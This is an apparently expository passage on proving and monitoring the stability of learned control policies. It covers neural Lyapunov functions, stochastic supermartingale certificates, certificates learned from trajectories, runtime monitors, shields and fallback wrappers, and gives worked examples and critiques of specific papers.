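V = 1.025x₁² + 0.038x₁x₂ + 0.022x₂²,

where x₁ is the angle and x₂ its rate of change. A solver first finds a small region in which the linear part of the closed loop outweighs the rest. It then shows that trajectories from a larger level set of V must enter that region. The result is an ellipse that extends about seven times as far along the velocity axis as along the angle axis.

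The built-in slopes prove nothing outside the small region, so its size matters. For the levitated iron ball in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the calculated limit is a radius of only 0.0617.

### What blocks proof in high dimensions

The number of state variables doesn't by itself determine whether verification is practical. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* trained a policy and distance metric for a ten-variable quadrotor in less than ten minutes, not counting compilation. It then verified that trajectories approach each other throughout a ten-dimensional box by checking 2¹⁰ (1,024) corner cases in parallel. The same approach would need about a million cases for 20 variables and 10¹⁵ for 50, so dimension eventually becomes a barrier.

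Well before that point, a policy trained only for reward can already be hard to verify because nothing in its training keeps the bounds tight, whereas the quadrotor's training adjusts the policy until the check succeeds. Larger networks are also harder to verify. Long and colleagues' verified policies have eight neurons per layer, while the unverified policy for the three-dimensional quadrotor in the SAC experiments has five layers of 256 neurons.

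A useful certificate may also have to cover a large region, such as every state a pendulum passes through as it swings up. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, interval methods often give uninformative bounds on large regions, and SMT solvers scale poorly. The multi-step condition makes a suitable V easier to find on such regions but harder to check. With M = 15, the program has to bound 15 successive passes through the policy and the system's equations, so its bounds can widen, just as computed reachable sets do.

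Training with a Lyapunov function removes these obstacles only if it ends in a formal check. *MSACL* (2025) presents an algorithm whose critic learns a Lyapunov function over several steps and uses it to guide the policy. The paper reports good stabilisation in tests but describes the learned certificates as empirical approximations and leaves formal verification to future work.

An engineer who cannot prove that a learned policy is stable can still use its critic to help decide when to trust it. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, combine a trained policy with a slower fallback controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there. At each step, the critic's estimate helps determine which one acts. Under stated assumptions, the combined controller has the same guarantee as the fallback, so the learned policy can improve performance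 without its own Lyapunov function.

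## Stability when the dynamics are random or known only from data

A Lyapunov proof for the cart-pole applies to a cart that obeys its equations exactly. Gusts and uneven track disturb real carts, and for many machines nobody has accurate equations. Engineers must then use averages over random disturbances, or recorded trajectories.

### Falling on average

With u = −1.5x, the closed loop of the doubling system halves the state at every step. If a random disturbance also adds +0.05 or −0.05 at each step, with equal probability, the state moves from x = 0.06 to either 0.08 or −0.02. The distance to the target, V = |x|, rises in the first case, so it is not a Lyapunov function. No other function works either, because the system no longer has an equilibrium: the disturbance moves the state away from zero as soon as it gets there.

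On average, however, V falls from 0.06 to 0.05. Mathematicians call a random sequence a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its present value. A gambler's fortune behaves like this in a game with fair or unfavourable odds. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey proofs that rest on two properties of supermartingales that never go below zero:

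- With probability 1, the sequence converges to some limit.
- If it starts at V₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V₀/λ. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. With a better chance, playing until the fortune reached 10 would be profitable on average.

They describe three certificates, each a non-negative function V of the state:

| Certificate | Condition on V | What it proves |
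|---|---|---|
| Ranking supermartingale | Falls by at least ε on average everywhere outside the target region | The system reaches the region with probability 1 |
| Stochastic barrier function | At most 1 at the start, at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe set, and never rises on average below that level | The system avoids the unsafe set forever with probability at least p |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | The same levels, and falls by at least ε on average below the upper one until the system reaches the target | The system reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least p |

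For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 throughout the unsafe set. The resulting 99% applies to each starting state separately and over unlimited time, whereas a failure rate from test runs is an average over starting states for runs of a fixed length.

The choice of V matters more than in the deterministic case. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides whether the state is halved or multiplied by 1.5. The average of x² grows by 25% per step, and the average of |x| stays the same. But the average of √|x| falls by 3.4% per step, and the state converges to zero with probability 1. After 100 tosses, a typical state is less than a millionth of its starting value, while the average of x² has grown by a factor of almost five billion because of a few rare runs in which the state becomes very large. Convergence with probability 1 does not imply mean-square stability, which requires the average squared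 distance to tend to zero.

### Reaching a region and staying in it

In the halving example, V = |x| falls by at least 0.01 on average outside ±0.06, so it is a ranking supermartingale for that region. The state reaches the region with probability 1 but can leave again, as the step from 0.06 to 0.08 shows. It eventually stays within ±0.1, because half of 0.1 plus the largest disturbance, 0.05, is 0.1. Early methods of this kind assumed that the state could not leave the target region after entering it.

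Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, try to remove the assumption. Their certificate has three conditions, in which L is the steepest slope of V and Δ is the largest distance the system can move in one step:

- V is never negative.
- Wherever V is at least M, it falls by at least ε on average.
- Outside the target region, V is at least M + LΔ + δ, for some positive δ.

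The second condition ensures that, with probability 1, the system reaches the inner set, where V is at most M. Just after the system leaves this set, V is at most M + LΔ. For the system to leave the target region as well, V must rise by a further δ, even though it decreases on average. By the gambler's inequality, the probability of this is at most (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ), which is below 1. Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the system leaves the region only finitely many times and so eventually stays there.

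This conclusion does not follow, because the inequality covers only one trip out of the inner set, and the system can return and leave again any number of times. A counterexample is a token on positions 0 to 100 that moves one place left with probability 0.7 and one place right with probability 0.3. At 0 it always moves to 1, and at 100 a move to the right leaves it in place. Let the target region be positions 0 to 5, and let V be the position. All three conditions hold, with M = 1, L = 1, Δ = 1, ε = 0.4 and δ = 4. But six moves to the right in a row, which have a probability of 0.07%, take the token out of the region from anywhere inside it. Over unlimited time, the token keeps leaving the region and spends about 1% of its time outside. Ansaripour and colleagues also derive a bound on the total number of steps spent outside, but in this example that number is infinite.

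The conditions prove that the system keeps returning to the inner set. To prove that it eventually stays in the region, an engineer can show separately that no disturbance takes the system out, or require that V never rises on average inside the region either. Chakarov and colleagues used the second option in 2016. Since V falls by at least ε on average at every step outside the region, the expected number of such steps is then at most V₀/ε, where V₀ is V's starting value. Ansaripour and colleagues avoided this certificate because their checking method needs a strict decrease, which is impossible where V is at its minimum.

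Their experiments would show little about balancing even if the theorem held, because the target region covers about 97% of the states considered for the linear system and about 98% for the pendulum. The pendulum's region includes angles of 166 degrees from upright, where it hangs almost straight down.

### Checking an average on a grid

The solvers that check ordinary Lyapunov functions need a formula for the next value of V. With a neural network and a random disturbance, the next value is an average with no known formula. The method that Chatterjee and colleagues survey therefore checks single points and uses slope limits to cover the states between them:

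1. Train a policy with PPO, giving a reward of 1 inside the target region and none elsewhere (with a penalty for any unsafe set).
2. Lay a grid over the states, so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point.
3. Train V, and usually the policy too, to make V fall on average. The training estimates each average from random disturbances and penalises steep slopes in both networks.
4. At each grid point, compute an upper bound on the expected next V. The program splits the range of disturbances into pieces, bounds V on each piece with interval arithmetic, and combines the bounds.
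5. Check that V falls by more than τK at every grid point where it has to fall. If it doesn't, add the failing points to the training set and return to step 3.

The number K comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If the constants of V, the system and the policy are L_V, L_f and L_π, then

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes V at the current state by at most L_Vτ. It changes the action by at most L_πτ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. Therefore, if V falls by more than τK from the grid point to its next state, it also falls from every state within τ of the grid point.

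For the halving example with V = |x|, the constants are 1, 2 and 1.5, so K is 6. With τ = 0.01, V has to fall by 0.06, which it does only outside ±0.12. With τ = 0.001, the check succeeds down to about ±0.056, close to the true limit of ±0.05. Most of the excess arises because K is calculated from separate constants for the system and the policy, which don't reflect that the action partly cancels the doubling.

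Ansaripour and colleagues tested two systems, each with two state variables and a grid of about four million cells. Training and checking took 61 minutes for the linear system and 44 minutes for the pendulum. At the same spacing per variable, a system with four variables would need about 16 trillion cells. However, the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the policy network. The policies tested have two layers of 128 neurons, compared with eight neurons per layer in the earlier proofs for deterministic systems.

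### Dependence on the starting policy

Step 1 is essential. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, varied the amount of PPO training before the loop began, with ten runs for each setting. They then trained either V alone, with the policy fixed, or both V and the policy.

| PPO iterations beforehand | Certified, policy fixed | Certified, policy also trained |
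|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 30 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 50 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The method never succeeded without PPO training. With it, the method certified 28 of 40 runs when the policy was trained together with the certificate V, and 25 when the policy was fixed. A difference of three runs on one two-variable system is weak evidence that training with V can repair a policy. Most of the stabilising therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward for being in the region, and V mainly confirmed the result. In one failed run, V decreased on average everywhere except at a single state in a corner. Correcting that state would have required both networks to change over the whole state space, which gradient descent is unlikely to achieve.

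### Regions of attraction with a probability

If the disturbance shrinks to zero at the target, the target remains an equilibrium and the state can converge to it. The coin-toss system is an example, because its disturbance is proportional to the state. Runs from the same starting state can then converge in some cases and diverge in others, so the definition of the region of attraction must include a probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, define the p-region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the state converges with probability at least p.

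Suppose that V falls on average at every state with V < c, except at the target. From a start x₀ in this set, the state then stays in the set and converges with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c.

The gambler's inequality applies here too, with c as the level that V must not reach. The probability that V stays below c is guaranteed to be at least 75% where V is a quarter of c, and this guarantee drops to zero at the edge of the certified region, where V equals c. For a quadratic V, the set with a 90% guarantee fills a tenth of the certified area in two dimensions and a thousandth of the certified volume in six.

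In continuous time, V's average rate of change includes an extra term that depends on the strength of the disturbance and the curvature of V. Where V curves upwards, a random push in one direction raises V more than an equal push in the opposite direction lowers it. Su and colleagues train a neural network V with a stochastic version of Zubov's equation and use dReal to check that V decreases on average. They use a quadratic function near the target, where the network is inaccurate, and multiply the two guarantees.

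They tested the method on an oscillator with two state variables and no controller. With a neural network, they certified a larger region than with a quadratic or polynomial function. But this region includes every state whose guaranteed probability of convergence is above zero, so the comparison doesn't show how much larger the 90% region is. They also simulated 10,000 runs from a state outside the undisturbed system's region of attraction, and more than 10% converged, so random disturbances can carry a state into that region as well as out of it.

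### Certificates learned from trajectories

All of these methods need the system's equations and the distribution of the disturbances. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) use only recorded trajectories of a system without random disturbances. They draw n random starting states, record the trajectory from each, and look for a function V that falls by a set margin along all of them. They prove that, with high probability, the share of new trajectories along which V fails to fall is at most roughly k/n, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V. The full bound also includes logarithms of n and constants that depend on the margin and V's slopes.

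This resembles the 3/n limit on the failure rate after n test runs without a failure. The factor k appears because the trajectories used to test V were also used to choose it. A bound on a policy becomes biased in the same way when the runs used to evaluate the policy are also used to select it. Testing V on new trajectories removes the factor.

Boffi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot that uses a hand-tuned controller to recover its stance after a random push. They counted a trajectory as a violation if V failed to decrease at one or more of 199 steps, whether or not the robot fell over. With 50,000 training trajectories and 10,000 test trajectories, the upper limit on the share of violations was typically 1.11%, at 99% confidence. When they set aside a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, it was 1.99%.

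Long and colleagues counted sampled states, which can give little weight to a small patch of violations near the target. Counting whole trajectories avoids this weakness, because the patch counts once for every trajectory that crosses it.

If the system is also incrementally stable, a small share of violations implies that V falls everywhere except in a ball around the target. Incremental stability bounds the distance between two trajectories in terms of the distance between their starting points. If the violating starting points occupy little volume, every starting point away from the boundary has a non-violating one nearby, and the two trajectories stay close enough for V to fall along both. But incremental stability is stronger than ordinary stability, so an engineer has to assume more about stability than the proof establishes.

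The number of trajectories needed to shrink the ball to radius r also grows quickly, like k/r^(2d), where k is the number of parameters of V and d is the number of state variables. Ignoring constants, a radius of 0.1 takes 10,000 trajectories per parameter for a pendulum (d = 2) and 100 million for a cart-pole (d = 4). Boffi and colleagues say that exponential growth with d is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

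### A finite-sample bound and REINFORCE

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, seek a stronger result for randomly disturbed systems without a model, namely a probability that the closed loop is mean-square stable. They make three assumptions:

- Under the policy, the distribution of states settles to a single long-run distribution.
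- The starting distribution covers every state near the target.
- The distribution approaches its long-run form fast enough. The distances between the two, added up over the first T steps, are at most 2T^κ, for some κ between 0 and 1.

Let c be the squared distance to the target, cut off at a maximum c̄, and let L be a candidate Lyapunov function that lies between two positive multiples of c, the larger being αc. The engineer records M trajectories of T steps and computes the average, over all steps, of

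L(next state) − L(present state) + a·c(present state),

where a is a positive constant. If this average is at most −ε and T is at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)), the theorem gives a probability of stability of at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁/T^(1−κ))/b₂]²),

with b₁ = (α + a)c̄ and b₂ = (2α + a)c̄. More trajectories reduce the sampling error, and longer ones reduce the difference between the recorded states and the long-run distribution. If the expression in square brackets were 0.1, for instance, 150 trajectories would give 95%. As with the earlier bounds, this figure describes the reliability of the test.

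The theorem's two conditions can never hold together. The changes in L along a trajectory add up to its last value minus its first. Since L is never negative and starts at no more than αc̄, it can't fall by more than αc̄ in total. But an average change of −ε over T steps requires a total fall of at least εT, and the condition on T makes εT at least b₁, which is larger than αc̄. With the settings that Han and colleagues list for their cart-pole test, and the smallest α those settings allow, T would have to be at least 150,000, whereas they used 250 steps. Over 150,000 steps, L would have to fall by 15 from a starting value of at most 10.

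The finite-data version builds on one for unlimited data, which shows why working with finite data is so difficult. Once the distribution of states has settled, the average of L is the same at every step, so the changes in L cancel and the condition requires only that the long-run average of c is zero. This is a performance claim with an exact threshold, and a finite number of runs can't distinguish an average of zero from a very small positive one.

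The same cancellation explains the link to REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient algorithms. REINFORCE runs the policy and adjusts the probability of each action according to the total cost that followed it. Han and colleagues differentiate their average with respect to the policy's weights and obtain almost the same rule, with the value of L at the end of the trajectory added to the cost. If L is c and a is 1, the two rules essentially coincide. Han and colleagues infer that REINFORCE moves a policy towards stability. Lowering an undiscounted cost that grows with distance does favour convergence, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is stable.

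In the cart-pole simulation, the new algorithm balanced the pole from several starting positions, while REINFORCE left the cart off target and the pole swaying. The two algorithms used different costs, however, so the added term may not explain the difference. The policy chooses at random between pushing left, pushing right and not pushing, with a positive probability for each in every state. Unless the randomness is switched off after training, the cart sometimes gets a full push even at the target, so the loop can't be mean-square stable.

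### Recovering the equations first

Engineers can also use the data to find the equations and then prove stability for them. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes that the rates of change are sums of known functions with unknown coefficients. For the levitated iron ball, it uses six functions, including the position, the control voltage and the product of two state variables. The method calculates the coefficients exactly from 50 recordings of the state, the voltage and the rates of change, provided that the recordings are noise-free and varied enough. It then trains the policy and V together and checks them with dReal.

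The samples only determine the coefficients, so the proof covers every state in the region, not just most of them. But it depends on the list of functions being complete. If the real system has a friction term that is missing from the list, the proof does not apply to it.

If the recordings are noisy, the method needs a known bound on the total noise, and V must decrease for every set of coefficients consistent with the recordings and that bound. Safe-exploration methods often use Gaussian-process models to estimate this kind of uncertainty from the data, but their guarantees usually hold only with high probability.

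The formal check still relies on samples near the target, where the proof requires an upper bound on the curvature of the closed loop. The method uses the largest value found at densely sampled points, which may be below the true maximum but never above it. For the iron ball, dReal leaves out a radius of 0.04 around the target, and the local proof covers a radius of 0.0617. The local proof would therefore fail to cover the gap if the true curvature were more than about 54% above the sampled maximum. For the second example, a chaotic system with three variables, the proof would still hold if the true curvature were eight times the sampled maximum.

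### What a sampled stability claim adds

Like a performance claim, a stability claim based on samples depends on their number and distribution. In the earlier example where x becomes x³, no number of samples starting within ±0.9 would show that V = x² rises beyond ±1. The 3/N rule for clean runs applies whether a failure means a high cost or a rise in V. Supermartingale proofs need no sampled trajectories but still depend on the assumed distribution of the disturbances. If a gust of size 1 occasionally hits the halving system, the state will keep leaving ±0.1, even with a proof for disturbances of 0.05.

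Testing V can still reveal instability that a score misses. The doubling system's optimal policy at γ = 0.3 passed a ten-step test, but x² rises at the first step from every nonzero start, so even one-step runs would expose the problem. In general, though, a rise in one candidate V is only a warning, since a different V might fall.

If the engineer later obtains a reliable model, a learned V can also be used to attempt a stability proof. A solver checks V at every state in a region, and if the check succeeds, the result holds for unlimited time, whereas more test runs only make the estimate of a score more precise.

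## Monitoring stability during learning and operation

A stability proof depends on a model of the system and on a fixed policy, but the model can become inaccurate and the policy can change once the system is running. Gusts may be stronger than assumed in the proof, parts wear out, and some controllers keep learning in use. Engineers therefore use runtime monitors, which check a stated condition at every step, and designs that limit or override what a learning algorithm does.

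### Two things that can be unstable

While a policy is learning, the network's weights can fail to settle even if the controlled system does, and vice versa. Suppose a learning algorithm adjusts K in the policy u = −Kx for the doubling system. If K settles at 0.9, the learning has converged, but the state grows by 10% per step. If K instead alternates forever between 1.4 and 1.6, the learning never converges, but the state shrinks by 76% every two steps.

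An engineer can analyse the learning and the system's dynamics together by treating the network's weights as state variables. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, does this for a neural network that corrects an aircraft's controls after damage. The network adjusts its weights according to the tracking error, not by reinforcement learning. Its update rule is a differential equation, like the equations for the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates, so a single Lyapunov function can cover them all. Tiwari models the damage as an unknown input, so the method searches for an assumption about the damage together with a proof that holds under it. He notes that even models with five variables are sometimes too large for automated tools, and suggests turning the certificates into runtime monitors.

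### What a monitor computes

For a system without random disturbances, a monitor can evaluate a Lyapunov function V at each step and signal whenever V does not decrease. With random disturbances, V sometimes increases even when the certificate is valid, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over multiple steps before it signals.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for stochastic barrier functions. They scale such a function B, which should never rise on average, to be at least 1 in the unsafe set. Their method works like a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that B will rise:

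1. Choose a stake λ, using only what has happened so far.
2. Observe the next state and compute the change in B, called δ.
3. Multiply the fortune by 1 + λδ.
4. Raise an alarm if the fortune reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the engineer accepts.

Suppose B takes the values 0.10, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.16, and the stake is always 5. The three changes in B multiply the fortune by 1.15, 0.95 and 1.20, which brings it to 1.31. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20.

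If the certificate B is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. The stake rises when B has recently tended to increase and drops to zero when B has tended to decrease. The stake never exceeds 1/B, so the fortune cannot become negative. The monitor needs no model of the system, and the same test works for any Lyapunov function that should never rise on average.

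### False alarms and late alarms

A low false-alarm rate delays the alarm. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and climbs steadily to 1, the lowest value it can have in the unsafe set. Because the stake is at most 1/B, each rise multiplies the fortune by at most the ratio of the new B to the old one. The fortune is then at most 10 when B reaches 1, which is too low to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. A better stake would not help, because a valid certificate that starts at 0.1 allows up to 10% of runs to reach 1, so one such run is not enough evidence against it at that level.

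Cao and colleagues let the engineer vary the threshold during a run of fixed length. In their default setting, with 400 steps and α = 5%, the threshold would start at about 1,100 and fall to 20, so early alarms need very strong evidence and the false-alarm rate stays below 5%. Their "impatient" setting would start at about 7 and rise to 20, which gives earlier alarms but raises the limit on the false-alarm rate to 13.6%. They prove that a threshold fixed in advance cannot guarantee the rate α for every such betting process if it drops below 1/α at any step.

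The guarantee also applies to each run separately. If every run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent runs would be 99.4%. Cao and colleagues suggest halving α from run to run to limit the total false-alarm probability, but by the tenth run the threshold would exceed 20,000.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it does not mean that the system is about to become unsafe. The system can also enter the unsafe set without an alarm, because even a valid certificate allows this with a small probability. The absence of alarms is only weak evidence that the certificate is correct. For example, a cart-pole that stays upright for a thousand hours tests its certificate only at states close to upright.

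### A monitor for NASA's F-15 network

Work at West Virginia University on NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System closely fits Seo's idea of stability verification as monitoring during learning. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested their monitor on an F-15 simulator. One neural network in the control system, trained beforehand, supplies numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls. Another program estimates the same numbers during flight. The monitored network learns the differences between the two sets of numbers online, though not by reinforcement learning. These differences grow when damage changes the aircraft.

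The monitor computes four "Lyapunov-like" functions from distances within the network and distances in its training data. Values near zero mean that the network represents the incoming data well. Each test lasted ten seconds, or 200 frames, with a failure at frame 100:

- When the left stabilator (a movable tail surface) stuck at 3 degrees, the functions spiked and returned towards zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds.
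- When the right aileron (a control surface on the wing) lost half its area, they spiked and took longer to return.

A separate detector compared each frame with 800 frames of normal flight. It also flagged the data recorded after each failure as abnormal, more strongly for the aileron failure.

These results show that the network adapted to the new data, but they do not show that the aircraft was stable. A network could accurately learn how a damaged aircraft responds while the aircraft is diving. A spike would not prove that the aircraft is unstable either, since the rest of the controller might keep it steady while the network adapts. The network recovered in both tests, so neither shows what the monitor does when learning diverges.

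*Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) combines several such functions into one degree of belief and reports that the monitoring system detects divergent learning. The paper calls the stability of adaptation a "heuristic measure of reliability". *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) proves that the learning converges if the data do not vary with time, and uses monitors when they do. The dissertation also measures the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms, and predicts how many learning cycles the network needs to recover from a disturbance of a given size.

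### Choosing only among controllers that make progress

Other designs prevent instability by restricting what the algorithm may try. Zribi and colleagues' controller restricts it mildly by using a stability margin to set the learning rate, but this provides no guarantee. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) provides a guarantee by letting the algorithm choose only among ready-made controllers, each of which lowers the same function L.

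If every available choice lowers L by at least Δ per step until the system reaches its goal region, the system gets there within L/Δ steps, rounded up. This holds for any sequence of choices, including random ones, so the learning algorithm can explore freely.

They tested the idea on a pendulum whose motor can supply only 22.5% of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. In their units, the pendulum's energy is 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it stands upright. L is 2 minus the energy, so torque in the direction of motion raises the energy and lowers L. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts up to the top. The algorithm chose a controller once per second. The table compares four sets of controllers, with 25 training runs for each.

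| Available controllers | First 10 tests that reached the goal | Average time, first 10 learning trials | Average time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always raise the energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96% | 35.8 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque only | 82% | 62.1 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque, plus a linear controller for balancing | 50% | 317 s | 18.7 s |

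In the first three rows, the motor switched off when the pendulum reached the right energy. In the last row, the algorithm had to choose the actions that would bring the pendulum to rest at the top.

The restricted algorithm reached the goal in every trial, and its longest learning trial took 34.6 seconds. Its final policy was 12% slower than the least restricted algorithm's. A pendulum gains energy slowly when it is moving slowly, so braking near the end of each swing saves time by turning it around sooner. The restricted algorithm could not brake this way because braking briefly lowers the energy.

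With the second set of controllers, only the learning trials were guaranteed to reach the goal eventually. During learning, the algorithm made 10% of its choices at random, and half of those raised the energy. Perkins and Barto prove that any fixed positive chance of progress at each step is enough for this guarantee, provided L has an upper limit. Tests had no random choices and so lost the guarantee, and some ran out of time. Even for the learning trials, the theorem gives no useful time limit. If the pendulum needed ten energy-raising choices in a row, the guaranteed chance of getting them in each ten steps would be about one in ten trillion.

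Even the restricted design guarantees only convergence, not asymptotic stability. If the pendulum starts at rest 0.02 radians from upright, both controllers push it away from the top, and it makes a full turn before returning.

### Exploring inside a certified region

Perkins and Barto's method needs controllers that are known to lower L. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the algorithm change the policy itself while it is still learning how the system behaves. They make these assumptions:

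- The system has no random disturbances, and its equations and the policy have known slope limits.
- A statistical model predicts the next state with error limits that hold everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. They use a Gaussian process, whose error limits narrow where it has data.
- The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V and a first policy that stabilises the system in some small region.

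In each round, the algorithm searches for the policy with the largest level set of V in which V decreases even under the worst prediction error. It checks this decrease using a grid and slope limits, like the method for stochastic certificates. Inside this set, it may try other actions if the model guarantees that the next state stays in the set. It picks the most informative of these actions and updates the model.

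Suppose the model predicts that the next state is 0.5x, with an error of at most 0.4x². Then V = |x| is certain to decrease only while 0.5|x| + 0.4x² is less than |x|, so the certified region is ±1.25. If new data halve the error bound to 0.2x², the region doubles to ±2.5.

The main guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region lies inside the true region of attraction. The bound δ on the failure probability covers all updates together, so it does not grow with the number of updates. In a simulation, the algorithm improved a neural-network policy for an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

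The guarantee depends on the error limits being correct. If the true error exceeds them at a state the algorithm hasn't visited, the next experiment there may leave the region of attraction. The grid also restricts the method to few state variables. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function as V, arguing that it falls whenever costs are positive away from the target. Their argument omits the discount factor, which can make the value function rise even in a stable loop. The grid check would reject such a V, so the omission affects the size of the region they can certify but not the correctness of the certificate.

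### Taking over before it is too late

During operation, a system can run an unverified policy and hand control to a verified fallback controller when the policy risks driving the system out of the safe region. One such arrangement is the Simplex architecture. A shield works similarly but replaces individual actions.

The switch must happen before the motor carries out an unsafe action. In the doubling system with a motor limited to a force of 1, a controller can bring the state back only from within ±1. If the state is 0.4 and the learned policy pushes outwards with full force, the next state is 1.8, from which no controller can recover. A monitor that checked only the present state would not detect this danger at 0.4. The monitor therefore has to check each proposed action in advance, which requires a model of the system.

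Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from linear controllers:

1. Generate a family of linear controllers by varying the costs and the system's equations in the standard optimal-control calculation.
2. Find a schedule for switching between them whose reachable sets avoid the unsafe region.
3. At each step, compute all the states that could follow the neural network's proposed action.
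4. If these states lie inside the verified reachable set or the original starting set, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the linear controller's action.

The shield operates during and after training, and the algorithm learns from the actions actually carried out. Since the proof covers only the linear controllers, its difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the neural network. Xiong and Jagannathan verified systems with more than 800 state variables, far more than in any of the neural Lyapunov proofs. However, they assume linear equations (which may change with time) and noise with known limits. An engineer can treat the error of a linear approximation as extra noise.

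The shield guarantees safety but not stability. One of Xiong and Jagannathan's training rewards even encourages continued motion, such as a robot staying above a minimum speed.

### What intervention costs or gains in reward

The wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues is designed for convergence instead. It needs no model during operation, but the fallback must reach the goal region from every state. No controller could meet this condition in the doubling system with a limited motor.

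The wrapper stores a reference value from the learned policy's critic. If the critic's estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the learned policy may still act at random, with a probability that shrinks over time.

The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate. The critic's estimates have an upper limit, so the reference can rise by ν only a finite number of times. The probability of letting the learned policy act by chance shrinks fast enough that, with probability 1, this also happens only a finite number of times. After that, the fallback acts alone and brings the system to the goal.

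This may take far longer than a typical run. For the pendulum, ν is 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is zero. If the first estimate were −100, the reference could rise about 6,450 times. The test runs last only 200 steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a single run.

Malaniya and colleagues tested weak and well-trained versions of each policy in 100 runs each. The table shows the average reward when the fallback supplied 83% to 90% of the actions. Its percentages give the share of runs that ended in the goal region, which was always 100% for the fallback alone and for the combination.

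| Task | Learned policy alone | Fallback alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak policy | −1,096 (0%) | −373 | −376 |
| Pendulum, well-trained | −341 (77%) | −373 | −203 |
| Cart-pole, weak policy | −1,156 (8%) | −763 | −614 |
| Cart-pole, well-trained | −625 (92%) | −763 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle, weak policy | −5,824 (5%) | −660 | −1,889 |
| Underwater vehicle, well-trained | −539 (100%) | −660 | −498 |

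The combination did better than either controller alone when the policies were well trained. With a weak policy, it nearly tripled the underwater vehicle's losses compared with the fallback, and the cart-pole's apparent gain was not statistically significant.

Giving the learned policy more chances can undo the practical benefit. In the most permissive setting, only 2% of the pendulum runs with the weak policy and 84% of those with the well-trained policy ended in the goal region. The same theorem covers this setting because the fallback would still take over eventually. The wrapper also does not keep the system out of unsafe states on the way to the goal.

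Cao and colleagues connected their monitor to a robot policy that acts on camera images and verbal instructions, and had each alarm trigger a fixed intervention. This reduced the number of unsafe runs and took little computing time, at 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### When the policy changes

A stability certificate for one policy does not apply to the next, and certifying every version separately does not guarantee stability when the algorithm switches between them. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a and b. Policy 1 turns (a, b) into (2b, 0), and policy 2 turns it into (0, 2a). Under either policy alone, the state reaches zero within two steps. But if the algorithm alternates between them, starting with policy 1, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), doubling in size at every step. Each policy passes the eigenvalue test and has a Lyapunov function, but no single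 Lyapunov function works for both.

In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train policies to bring the probability distribution of a system's states to a target distribution. One of their theorems shows that, for a policy and a Lyapunov function from a single stage of learning, the function decreases if its estimated decrease is larger than the possible errors in the estimate. The theorem assumes that both stay fixed throughout deployment. Shen and colleagues state explicitly that it does not establish stability during updates and that exploration needs further guarantees. Each certificate also has a probability of error, and these probabilities can add up over many updates.

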